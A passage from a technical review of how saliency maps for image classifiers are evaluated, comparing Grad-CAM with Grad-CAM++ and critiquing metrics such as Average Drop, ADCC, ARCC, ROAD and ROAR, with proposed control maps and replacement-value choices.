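Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. To test whether this matters, Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept them and repeated the VOC 2007 experiment with VGG-16. The Average Drop rose from 19.53% to 32.43%, which is worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54%. The altered method beat Grad-CAM on only 26.09% of images.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, argue that this restriction accounts for nearly all the improvement. They measured α on VGG-16 with 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, and found that it was usually close to 1/2. For one sample image, the term added to 2 in α's denominator mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which puts α between about 0.47 and 0.56.

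If α is always 1/2, the Grad-CAM++ weights are proportional to those of a simpler method that sets negative gradients to zero before averaging. Lerma and Lucas call this method Grad-CAM⁺ and note that some software already calls it Grad-CAM. A paper's "Grad-CAM" score may therefore come from a method much closer to Grad-CAM++ than the name suggests.

They also dispute the derivation of α. It starts from one equation per class, which can't determine a separate coefficient for every cell of every feature map. It then differentiates as if the coefficients were constants, although they depend on the activations. Even the choice of exp(S^c) is arbitrary, because exp(λS^c) would be just as smooth for any positive λ and would give

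α^k_ij = 1 / (2 + λ · g · Σ_{a,b} A^k_ab).

Although these objections undermine the theoretical case for the formula, it could still produce good maps, so Lerma and Lucas compared the three methods on 4,219 images for which VGG-16 gave the correct class a confidence above 0.5. They rescaled each map to the 0–1 range, used it as a soft mask on the image, and divided the confidence under one method by the confidence under another. The table gives the geometric mean of these ratios, so 1.24 means that confidence was typically 24% higher under the first method.

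| Comparison | Maps from logit gradients | Maps from probability gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

On a logarithmic scale, positive gradients alone account for about 70% of the gain with logit gradients and about 90% with probability gradients. The claim that Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM⁺ are practically equivalent fits the results with probability gradients better. One standard deviation in the ratio between the two methods was a factor of about 1.5 in either direction with logit gradients and about 1.1 with probability gradients. The logit column is the fairer test of the 2017 method, which uses the exponential of the logit and so gives the same map as the logit after rescaling.

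Lerma and Lucas also report that α is numerically unstable, with extreme values of about −1.4 million and 560,000. This should rarely affect a finished Grad-CAM++ map. If a feature map has no negative values, the denominator of α can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies those terms by zero. Where the gradient is positive, α lies between 0 and 1/2.

However, the instability could have damaged the version of Grad-CAM++ that kept negative gradients, so that experiment may exaggerate how much the restriction matters. Grad-CAM⁺ gives a cleaner comparison because it differs from Grad-CAM only in how it treats negative gradients.

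Neither experiment establishes that keeping only positive gradients highlights better features. Both used soft masks, and discarding negative gradients tends to broaden the map, so part of the gain could still come from showing the model more of the image.

### Later measurements

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, measured the drop and the size of the maps, using soft masks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks. Their complexity score is the map's average value as a percentage, so a map that keeps the whole image scores 100. They also ran insertion tests. Each table cell gives Grad-CAM first and Grad-CAM++ second.

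| Network | Average Drop (lower is better) | Complexity | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.42 / 32.88 | 15.65 / 26.33 | 19.56 / 36.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 42.90 / 17.85 | 23.04 / 44.63 | 41.47 / 44.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 32.99 / 12.82 | 22.24 / 43.99 | 48.48 / 53.51 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38 / 11.38 | 22.51 / 43.94 | 47.47 / 56.65 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.06 / 11.12 | 25.57 / 48.66 | 50.30 / 56.05 |
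| ResNeXt-101 | 24.12 / 9.74 | 25.45 / 46.27 | 61.04 / 62.90 |

Grad-CAM++ has less than half of Grad-CAM's Average Drop on every network, but its maps keep 1.7 to 2.0 times as much of the image. Poppi and colleagues warn that drop alone can mislead, and they built a nearly uniform map with a drop close to zero to show this. They combine drop, complexity and the map's stability into one score, on which Grad-CAM++ leads by 22 points on VGG-16 and by smaller margins on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Grad-CAM leads on the other three networks by 3 points or less.

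The insertion results are harder to attribute to brightness, because insertion, like LeRF, depends only on the order of the pixels. Grad-CAM++ did better on all six networks, although on ResNeXt-101 the difference was less than 2 points. Some of its lead could come from ties. Where Grad-CAM gives a large area a score of zero, the tester has to add those pixels in an arbitrary order, whereas Grad-CAM++ may still rank them. A better order would raise the area under the curve even if the brightest pixels in Grad-CAM++ were no better chosen than those in Grad-CAM.

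Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, found a different pattern with ResNet-50. They used soft masks, tracked the true class, and sampled up to 2,000 images from each of six datasets, four of them of plant diseases. Grad-CAM++ had the lower drop on five of the six datasets, but Grad-CAM had the higher Increase in Confidence on five and the larger insertion area on four. On VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ had a lower drop than Grad-CAM (5.72% against 10.97%) but a worse order by the insertion test, with an area of 73.64 against 79.70.

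*Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports a near tie on the ImageNet validation set. The average drop was 17.94% for Grad-CAM and 18.44% for Grad-CAM++, and Increase in Confidence was 19.15% and 19.75% respectively. The paper uses soft masks, but its drop formula does not clip negative values to zero, so a single image on which confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.50 contributes −900% and cancels the complete loss of confidence on nine others.

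Feng and colleagues worked with AlexNet and VGG-16 but don't say which network produced these scores. It was probably AlexNet. Their timing figures give 256 forward passes per image for Score-CAM, which needs one for each feature map, and the last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps in AlexNet and 512 in VGG-16. The 2017 drops on AlexNet were 82.86% for Grad-CAM and 62.75% for Grad-CAM++. Feng and colleagues' printed formula for Grad-CAM++ lacks the step that discards negative gradients. If their code lacked it too, the near tie would fit the finding that Grad-CAM++ loses its advantage without that step.

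Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) report the clearest reversal in *AgroVisNet*. They trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, then tested it with soft masks on 200 images from the test set. The average drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, and Grad-CAM also had the higher Increase in Confidence. Grad-CAM produced broader maps than Grad-CAM++ on this network. The method with the broader maps also had the lower drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested.

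One possible reason for the reversal in breadth is that AgroVisNet uses swish, an activation function that can return small negative values. If the feature maps contain such values, a feature map with a positive weight can subtract from the total as well as add to it.

Mandal and colleagues also ran insertion starting from a blurred image, and the two methods scored 0.932 and 0.925. The methods differed by 20 percentage points in Average Drop but by only 0.007 in insertion area, which suggests that they rank pixels about equally well here and differ mainly in how much of the leaf they keep bright. A random order scored 0.902, so neither method had much room to stand out. The insertion scores are therefore weak support for Mandal and colleagues' conclusion that the highlighted region is sufficient.

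### Comparing scores across papers

Three of these papers report scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with soft masks. Each cell in the table again lists the Grad-CAM score first and the Grad-CAM++ score second.

| Source | Average Drop | Increase in Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 30.36 / 28.90 | 22.11 / 22.16 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 32.99 / 12.82 | 24.27 / 40.63 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 26.32 / 23.60 | 30.15 / 27.25 |

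Grad-CAM++ has the lower Average Drop in all three papers, but its lead ranges from 1.5 to 20 percentage points. On Increase in Confidence, Grad-CAM++ does much better in one paper, Grad-CAM does better in another, and the two tie in the third. Grad-CAM++'s Average Drop varies by 16 points across the papers, while Grad-CAM's varies by less than 7. On VGG-16, however, Grad-CAM's varies more, from 46.56% on ImageNet in 2017 to 66.42% in 2021, while Grad-CAM++'s went from 36.84% to 32.88%.

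Differences in the rescaling of the maps, the class tracked, the sample of images or the code for either method could produce such gaps.

The two methods' scores are comparable within one paper, where they share the images, the network and the mask. Across papers, it is reasonable to count how often each method scores better, but not to subtract one paper's score from another's or to average the margins. Scores from hard masks belong in a separate comparison. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), for instance, computes Average Drop after keeping the top 50% of pixels. A method therefore can't gain by keeping more of the image, so the paper's scores measure something different from those in the table.

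Wang and colleagues tested only Grad-CAM, so its good score for sufficiency order (S-Ord) is not evidence for Grad-CAM++. A fair S-Ord comparison of the two would need to use the same number of pixels from each map. Including Grad-CAM⁺ would also show whether the coefficients α improve the order.

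## Detecting maps that score well without locating evidence

The whole image is always sufficient for the model's prediction, so a map that scores every pixel 1 has an Average Drop of zero without locating any evidence. Real methods can also benefit from highlighting too much of the image, though to a lesser degree, because adding irrelevant regions to a good map rarely lowers the model's confidence.

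### Fake-CAM

Poppi and colleagues called their nearly uniform map Fake-CAM. It gives every pixel a score of 1 except the one in the top-left corner, which gets 0. They describe it as a weighted sum of N feature maps in which every cell but the top-left has a weight of 1/N. Taken literally, this would give an uneven heatmap, the average of the feature maps. To get the nearly uniform map, one has to add up the weights without multiplying them by the feature maps.

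They compared Fake-CAM with five real methods on VGG-16 and four on ResNet-50. Score-CAM was the best real method on both networks.

| Network | Average Drop, Fake-CAM | Average Drop, Score-CAM | Increase, Fake-CAM | Increase, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 26.13 | 45.51 | 24.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 8.61 | 47.54 | 46.00 |

A map that changes only one pixel can have an Increase in Confidence of over 45% because the measure counts a rise of any size. Blackening that pixel shifts the confidence very slightly, up on some images and down on others. A map with no zeros would leave the confidence unchanged, so its Increase would be 0%.

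Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both Average Drop and Increase for all six networks they tested. Their table supports this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM has a higher Increase than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%).

Adding a test of necessity doesn't expose the map of ones, because the map also scores almost perfectly on that test. *DD-CAM* (2026) and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) both report Average Drop in Deletion, the confidence lost when the highlighted regions are hidden, where higher is better. A map of ones highlights the whole image, so hiding what it highlights leaves a blank image, and the drop should be close to 100%.

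### ADCC

Average DCC (ADCC), the combined score from Poppi and colleagues, has three components, and a map of ones fails it.

Coherency measures how closely the map stays the same when the model is given only what the map highlights. The tester computes a map, multiplies the image by it, and applies the same attribution method to the result. Coherency is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so two unrelated maps score about 0.5.

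**Complexity** is the map's average score and should be low. The paper writes it as the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute scores, but reports it as a percentage, which implies division by the number of pixels.

**Average Drop** is the usual measure with a soft mask.

With all three as fractions, ADCC is their harmonic mean, after subtracting the two that should be low from 1:

ADCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)].

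A higher score is better. The harmonic mean is close to zero whenever one of its terms is, so a map that fails completely on one component scores close to zero even if it does well on the other two.

| Map | Coherency | 1 − Complexity | 1 − Average Drop | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of ones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.981 | 0.580 | 0.914 | 0.781 |

For Score-CAM, the calculation is 3/(1.019 + 1.726 + 1.094) = 0.781, which matches the published 78.14%. With an ordinary average, the map of ones would have scored 0.67.

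Pearson correlation is undefined for a constant map, because the map's standard deviation is zero. Fake-CAM avoids this problem by setting one pixel to zero, and its coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image. For one zero pixel in a 224 × 224 image, the formula gives an ADCC of 0.006%, which rounds to the published 0.01%.

In Couairon and colleagues' comparison of ten upsamplers, ADCC gives a different ranking from Average Drop. SAPA has the lowest Average Drop but comes second to last on ADCC, with 55.4, because its maps cover so much of the image. LiFT, which has the highest drop and the smallest maps, comes last with 53.0. Their own upsampler, JAFAR, has the highest ADCC, 73.3, although its drop is only the fourth lowest.

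Eshghi and colleagues list ADCC among the metrics in use in 2026, and *DD-CAM* reports it. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* uses it as one of its three main measures but warns that such metrics can mislead.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, object that an empty map gets the best complexity score and that meaningless maps can have high coherency. They conclude that ADCC has the same limitations because it only combines these measures. This conclusion goes too far, because an empty map loses nearly all the model's confidence, which brings ADCC's harmonic mean down to about zero. ADCC handles the extremes but is weak in the middle of the range.

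### A map at half brightness

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found that a trivial map, HalfCAM, does well on ADCC. It assigns 0.5 to every pixel except one set to 0 and one set to 1. Because the scores already range from 0 to 1, min-max rescaling leaves the map unchanged.

HalfCAM dims the whole photograph by half. Its complexity is 0.5 and its coherency is 1, because the map doesn't depend on the image. If the model loses 10% of its confidence on the dimmed photograph, then

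ADCC = 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73,

about the same as Grad-CAM++ had on ResNeXt-50 in the experiments by Poppi and colleagues.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks: ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Both its Average Drop and its ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. (Their printed formula for Average Drop divides by the confidence on the explanation map instead of the intact image. This is probably a misprint, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would then count as a drop of 300%.)

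Complexity is a flawed measure because it depends on the map's brightness, although it is meant to limit how much of the image the map highlights. A map that keeps half the pixels at full brightness and one that keeps all of them at half brightness both have a complexity of 0.5, but only the first singles out particular pixels. A darker map could score higher than HalfCAM. If a model lost only 20% of its confidence on a photograph at 30% brightness, the ADCC would be 0.82, higher than Score-CAM's 0.78 on ResNet-50.

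A hard mask removes this loophole if the tester also counts the pixels it keeps. If the mask keeps every pixel with an attribution above zero, HalfCAM keeps almost the whole image. A complexity measure based on the share of pixels kept would then be close to 1, and ADCC would fall to about zero.

### ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop in the formula with ROAD (Remove and Debias), a test that runs removal in both orders. At 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels removed, the tester subtracts the class confidence under MoRF from the confidence under LeRF, then averages the four differences. This is the area between perturbation curves (ABPC) sampled at four points. ROAD fills in removed pixels by blending them with their surroundings and adding noise. The new score is

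ARCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD].

A uniform map gives no basis for keeping one pixel over another in either order, so its ROAD and ARCC are both about zero. In the experiment with 1,000 photographs, both were low for HalfCAM, a map of ones with a single zero, and a map of random scores, but high for the real methods.

The second piece of evidence comes from synthetic images. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. Every class had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background could not help a model tell the classes apart. The models reached about 99% accuracy on test images. The researchers took the pixels of the shape as the correct map and measured how closely maps from ten attribution methods matched it. They then measured how well each evaluation metric correlated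 with that match. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest.

On FunnyBirds, the dataset of computer-generated birds, Average Drop again had the lowest correlation with the benchmark's own score. ARCC and ROAD did not differ significantly there, so the coherency and complexity terms had no measurable effect.

These results are good evidence that ROAD detects uniform maps and that Average Drop alone is a poor guide, but weaker evidence that a high ARCC means a map has found the features the model uses. The 99% accuracy makes it reasonable to assume that the model used the shape, but the model may have needed only part of it, such as one corner of a square. A map that highlighted only that corner would match the "correct" map poorly. Nieradzik and colleagues make the same point about photographs, where one part of an object may be enough to determine the class.

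Domeniconi and colleagues applied the CAM methods to the shallowest stage of each network, where maps tend to be noisy, whereas most papers use the last convolutional layer. They acknowledge that the synthetic images lack the variety of natural scenes.

Darkening a map could also raise its ARCC without improving its ranking of the pixels. Average Drop with a soft mask penalises a map that is too dark, but ARCC uses ROAD, which depends only on the order of the pixels. Coherency is therefore the only part of ARCC that can counteract the gain from lowering complexity by darkening everything below the maximum. Domeniconi and colleagues tested the opposite change. Raising each score in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8 brightened the map and lowered its ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63, while its ROAD stayed at 0.71. They present this as an advantage over ROAD, because ARCC can detect overly broad maps.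 But raising the scores to a power above 1 would darken the map, and could raise its ARCC even though the ranking hadn't improved.

Their own method, RefineCAM, seems to benefit from this. It multiplies the map from one layer by the maps from all deeper layers. In one experiment, they compared this product with the geometric mean, which is a root of the product and so ranks the pixels in the same order. The product had the higher ARCC for four of five CAM methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 with Grad-CAM++. Two maps with the same order must have the same ROAD, apart from the random noise in the filled-in pixels, so the difference in ARCC has to come from complexity and coherency, although they suggest that multiplication filters out noise more effectively.

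The formula also needs a rule for negative values of ROAD, which occur when the model keeps more confidence under MoRF than under LeRF. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD of −0.4, the printed formula gives an ARCC of 6, although the score should not exceed 1. Like the ABPC, ROAD can be high because of MoRF alone, so a claim about sufficiency still needs the LeRF result.

### What a ranking test catches and misses

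A map of ones gains no advantage on Least Relevant First (LeRF) because it doesn't rank the pixels for removal. If the tester breaks ties at random, the map gets the same LeRF score on average as a random ranking.

This protection depends on the rule for ordering tied pixels. Poppi and colleagues also ran insertion on Fake-CAM, which has only two distinct scores, so their software must have determined nearly the whole order in which pixels were restored. Fake-CAM had a smaller insertion area than every real method on five of the six networks, but on VGG-16 its area was 35.70, well above Grad-CAM's 19.56. The paper doesn't give the rule for ties. If the software restored pixels row by row, the model would have received connected strips of the photograph, which may be easier to recognise than scattered pixels.

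A ranking can also score well by following the structure of the image, without reference to the model. Nieradzik and colleagues tested this by using the output of the Canny edge detector, a standard program that marks outlines in a picture, as an attribution map. They compared it with 14 attribution methods and a random map on three datasets and five networks. When insertion started from a black image, the edge map averaged 0.401, higher than plain gradients at 0.371 and the random map at 0.302. They thought the edge map should come second to last, but it did so in only 4 of the 15 combinations of dataset and network.

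They take this as evidence that the metric is unreliable, and attribute the problem to distribution shift. The result could also mean that edges are reasonable pixels to keep. Edge pixels on a black background form a line drawing, and a network may well recognise a duck from its outline. The edge map would then be sufficient, even though it can't explain what the model used in the intact photograph. The gap of 0.03 is also small compared with the variation between the 15 combinations, where the standard deviation is above 0.2 for both maps.

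The shape of the mask can also supply evidence. For example, a model might mistake a rounded patch for a balloon. If a map highlights exactly the area inside a duck's outline, the kept region is duck-shaped, and the model may respond to that silhouette regardless of the pixels inside it. This could improve the score of any map that traces objects accurately, both late in a LeRF run and in Average Drop with a hard mask.

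To check whether the shape of the mask contributes to the class score, a tester can fill the kept region with a flat colour and leave the replacement value everywhere else. The shape is contributing if the score is well above the score for an empty image. For a soft mask, the tester can multiply the map by a plain grey image instead.

### Using one metric to design and to judge

Designers may unintentionally produce a method that benefits from these weaknesses if they optimise it for the metric they later report. SyCAM, a program by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, explicitly optimises for a metric the user chooses. It generates formulas for combining feature maps and keeps those that score best, using syntax-guided synthesis to restrict the search to formulas that a given grammar allows.

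Luque-Cerpa and colleagues want users to be able to choose which property their heatmaps should have, such as robustness or similarity to a ground truth. A good score shows that the program worked for that purpose. It is much weaker evidence that its map explains the model better than a map from Grad-CAM++, which nobody optimised for the same metric in the same way. If the metric is Average Drop, the search can favour formulas that keep more of the image visible. Testing the chosen formula on new images would show whether its advantage generalises, but not whether its maps locate the evidence, because a broad map also has a low drop on new images.

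*Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) optimises the map separately for each image. The method adjusts the map to maximise the masked image's class score (*poster optiCAM*, 2023), which is almost the same quantity that Average Drop and Increase in Confidence measure. The poster identifies Fake-CAM as a trivial solution for those two metrics and adds Average Gain to complement them. Fake-CAM should have almost no Average Gain, because it barely changes the image. But Average Gain rises with the model's confidence on the masked image, so it is no more independent of Opti-CAM's objective than the other two metrics.

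Composite metrics are open to the same objection. Domeniconi and colleagues introduced ARCC and RefineCAM in one paper and used ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM. RefineCAM improved on the base method in 13 of 20 comparisons on ImageNet, but in only one of five on Swin-Tiny. A metric not used to design RefineCAM would be a stronger test, particularly one that doesn't reward darker maps.

### Controls to run beside a result

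Control maps show how well a map could score without locating evidence. They have to go through the same test as the real map, with the same images, type of mask and replacement value.

| Control | How to build it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Map of ones | Score every pixel 1 and skip min-max rescaling, which would divide zero by zero | Whether the metric rewards keeping the whole image |
| Uniform map | Give every pixel the real map's average score, again without rescaling | Whether dimming the image evenly does as well |
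| Centred blob | Place a smooth bright spot in the middle of the image, with its width chosen to match the real map's average score | How much comes from photographers putting the subject in the centre |
| Random map with the same total mass | Shift the real map by a random distance, wrapping it around the edges of the image | Whether the location of the high scores matters |

"Total mass" here means the sum of the scores. Shuffling the map's pixels also preserves this sum, but it scatters the map, which makes the comparison unfair for a method that highlights connected regions. Shifting the map keeps every score and most of the shape. Shuffling works well for gradient maps, which are already scattered.

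When comparing real methods, the tester should also match the area kept. With a hard mask, the tester can keep the same number of top-scored pixels from each map, say 10%, 20% and 40% of the image, and break ties at random. Matching the average area over a dataset is not enough, because a method could keep a larger area on images where the model needs more and a smaller area on the rest. *Shap-CAM* (2022) partly controls for area by limiting the number of positive pixels in each map before computing Average Drop.

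Hard masks are better for this comparison because a soft mask has no single area to match. The tester can equalise the total mass of two soft masks, but one map may spread it thinly over the whole image while the other concentrates it in a small region.

Suppose that with 20% of the pixels kept, a method has an Average Drop of 18%, a centred blob has 22% and a shifted copy of the method's map has 55%. The gap between the method and its shifted copy shows that location matters. But the blob, which ignores both the image and the model, does only 4 percentage points worse than the method. To check whether this difference is more than noise, the tester can subtract the method's drop from the blob's for each image and compute a confidence interval for the average difference.

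## Choosing the replacement value and reading conflicts between removal orders

Control maps are tested with the same replacement value as the real map, so they can't show whether that value has distorted all the results. The risk of distortion is greatest when little of the original image is left, which is also when Least Relevant First (LeRF) gives its best evidence about sufficiency.

### Distribution shift

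An image classifier learns from whole photographs, but late in a LeRF run it receives a few original pixels surrounded by grey, noise or blur. This mismatch with its training data is distribution shift. If the class score falls, the kept pixels may hold too little evidence, or the model may respond badly to what surrounds them. Most Relevant First (MoRF) is less affected because its most informative steps come while most of the image is intact. The masked images in Average Drop are also unfamiliar to the model, with a bright patch that fades into black or stops at a sharp edge.

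Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, measured how large the effect can be. They set a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph to the mean colour. A ResNet-50 network that classified 76.7% of intact photographs correctly got 0.5% of the altered ones right. A new network, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most photographs, but the original network couldn't use it. Missing information explains at most 13 of the 76 percentage points by which the original network's accuracy fell. Scattered pixels are probably a harder case than the connected patch that remains late in a LeRF run on a Grad-CAM map, so the effect may be smaller in such a run.

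*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) uses a model with features x and y to explain why the response to unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrary. Training determines the boundary between two classes only where there are data. Elsewhere, its position depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. In the paper's example, x alone separates the classes, but setting y to zero moves the points into a region with no training data, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A tester would conclude that y is the important feature, but setting y to a different constant could have left every point on the correct side of the boundary.

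### What each replacement value leaves behind

A replacement value can fail by leaving evidence in the image or by adding something that the model uses as evidence. Most of the common choices do both to some degree.

| Replacement value | What it can leave | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Features that were already zero | Black shapes with sharp edges |
| Dataset mean | Outlines at lower contrast, and plain areas close to the mean | Flat shapes |
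| Blur | Colours and large shapes | Smooth patches beside sharp ones |
| Random noise | Little inside the removed region | Fine texture all over it |
| Estimate from neighbours | Whatever the neighbours reveal about the removed pixel | Colours that spread out from the kept pixels |

Setting a pixel to zero removes nothing if the pixel is already black, as in the gaps that distinguish one handwritten digit from another. If the inputs are standardised to a mean of zero, as in the experiments in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019), zero is the mean colour instead of black.

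Tomsett and colleagues found that replacing every pixel along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove the edge. Random colours removed edges more successfully, which improved the MoRF scores of maps that highlight edges. But random colours also seem to disturb the network, as in the comparison by Samek and colleagues.

Qin and colleagues used a milder kind of noise, replacing each removed pixel with the value at the same position in a randomly chosen training image. The background has realistic colours at each position, but neighbouring pixels no longer match. They show that the kept squares are easy to spot against blur or a mean colour but much harder to spot against this background.

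A generative model could fill the removed region with a more realistic background, but a good one can restore the evidence that the tester removed. If a duck's bill is still visible, the model may fill in the rest of the duck, and the class score would then depend on what the model has learned about ducks. Qin and colleagues raise this objection to a perfect inpainting model, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) adds that the tester loses precise control over what has changed.

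Cai and colleagues have a broader objection to choosing the replacement value independently of the attribution method. Many methods explain the difference between an input and a baseline. Integrated Gradients, for example, may compare a photograph with a black image. Replacing pixels with blurred ones then tests the map on a different comparison from the one it was computed for. This is a good reason to include the method's own baseline among the replacement values, but using only that baseline could favour the method over others that have a different baseline or none.

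### Class information in the shape of the mask

The set of removed pixels can reveal the class even when the remaining pixel values don't. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

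I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is all the information the altered image contains about the class. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image, and it offsets the second term if the mask is hard to infer from that image.

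Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, each equally likely. A correct map highlights the object, and MoRF replaces the object with grey. The background reveals nothing further, so the first term is 0. The location of the grey patch reveals the side, so the second term is 1 bit. The patch is visible in the altered image, so the third term is 0. The altered image therefore still holds the full bit, and a classifier trained on such images could be right every time. The map would fail MoRF even though it located the object exactly. In LeRF, where a high score is good, the same leak would help a map.

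To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from the masks alone. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on masks from a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the image, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to pick out the replaced pixels, and it made almost no errors when the replacement value was fixed.

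This analysis applies most directly to tests that train a new classifier on the altered images, because that classifier can learn to predict the class from the mask. Without retraining, a model can't learn this association, although it may still respond to a mask whose outline resembles an object.

### Noisy linear imputation

This work by Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD, the test that Domeniconi and colleagues built into ARCC. ROAD hides the mask with noisy linear imputation.

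1. Keep the original values of the pixels that remain, and treat each removed pixel as an unknown.
2. Write one equation per unknown that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights sum to 1.
3. Solve the equations together, because removed pixels next to each other appear in each other's equations.
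4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.
5. Run the model on the result and record its output. ROAD doesn't retrain the model.

For example, suppose two removed pixels, a and b, are side by side. The known neighbours contribute 0.50 to a and 0.40 to b. Solving a = 0.50 + b/6 and b = 0.40 + a/6 gives a = 0.583 and b = 0.497. The method then adds noise to both values.

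Averaging works because neighbouring pixels are very similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. This similarity also means that the estimate can restore part of what the tester removed. Late in a LeRF run, the colours of the whole image have to be estimated from a few kept pixels, and Qin and colleagues consider the method unsuitable when so few remain.

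Rong and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the rankings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the test. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Rankings compared | Fixed replacement value | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
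| MoRF with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| LeRF with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The noise-averaged version of Integrated Gradients accounts for much of the reported change. With a fixed replacement value and retraining, it had the best LeRF result and the worst MoRF result of the four Integrated Gradients variants, which is the pattern a leak through the mask would produce. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first in both orders.

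The high correlations in the last two rows suggest that retraining adds little once the replacement hides the mask. Skipping retraining cut the time for one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The evidence is narrow, though, because all eight methods are variants of either Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. Rong and colleagues report similar results on Food-101, a dataset of larger food photographs.

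Agreement between the orders doesn't prove that the test is correct, either. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one attribution method might be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues deal with distribution shift by training a new model on each altered dataset. Their procedure, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), computes an attribution map for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels with the mean colour. They then train a network from random starting weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. As in MoRF, lower accuracy indicates a better attribution map. They used shares from 10% to 90% and trained five networks for each condition.

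A network trained this way learns that the mean colour carries no evidence by itself, so the replacement is now familiar. On all three datasets, the new networks were more accurate when the removed pixels were those highlighted by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation than when they were chosen at random. Taken at face value, this result means that the three methods are worse than guessing.

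Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, Keep and Retrain, which retains the highest-scored pixels and replaces the rest. Higher accuracy is better in this test, which makes it the retraining counterpart of LeRF. The attribution methods' accuracies fell within a very narrow range, and Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR because it separated the methods more clearly.

With retraining, the test measures what a new model can learn instead of what the original model uses. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a model chose one class over another, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the dataset's key features. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are equal in every training example. The correct map highlights x₁. When ROAR removes x₁, the new model learns to use x₂ and accuracy stays the same, so the correct map looks useless.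 Keep and Retrain passes the correct map, but it also passes a map that highlights x₂, which the original model ignores.

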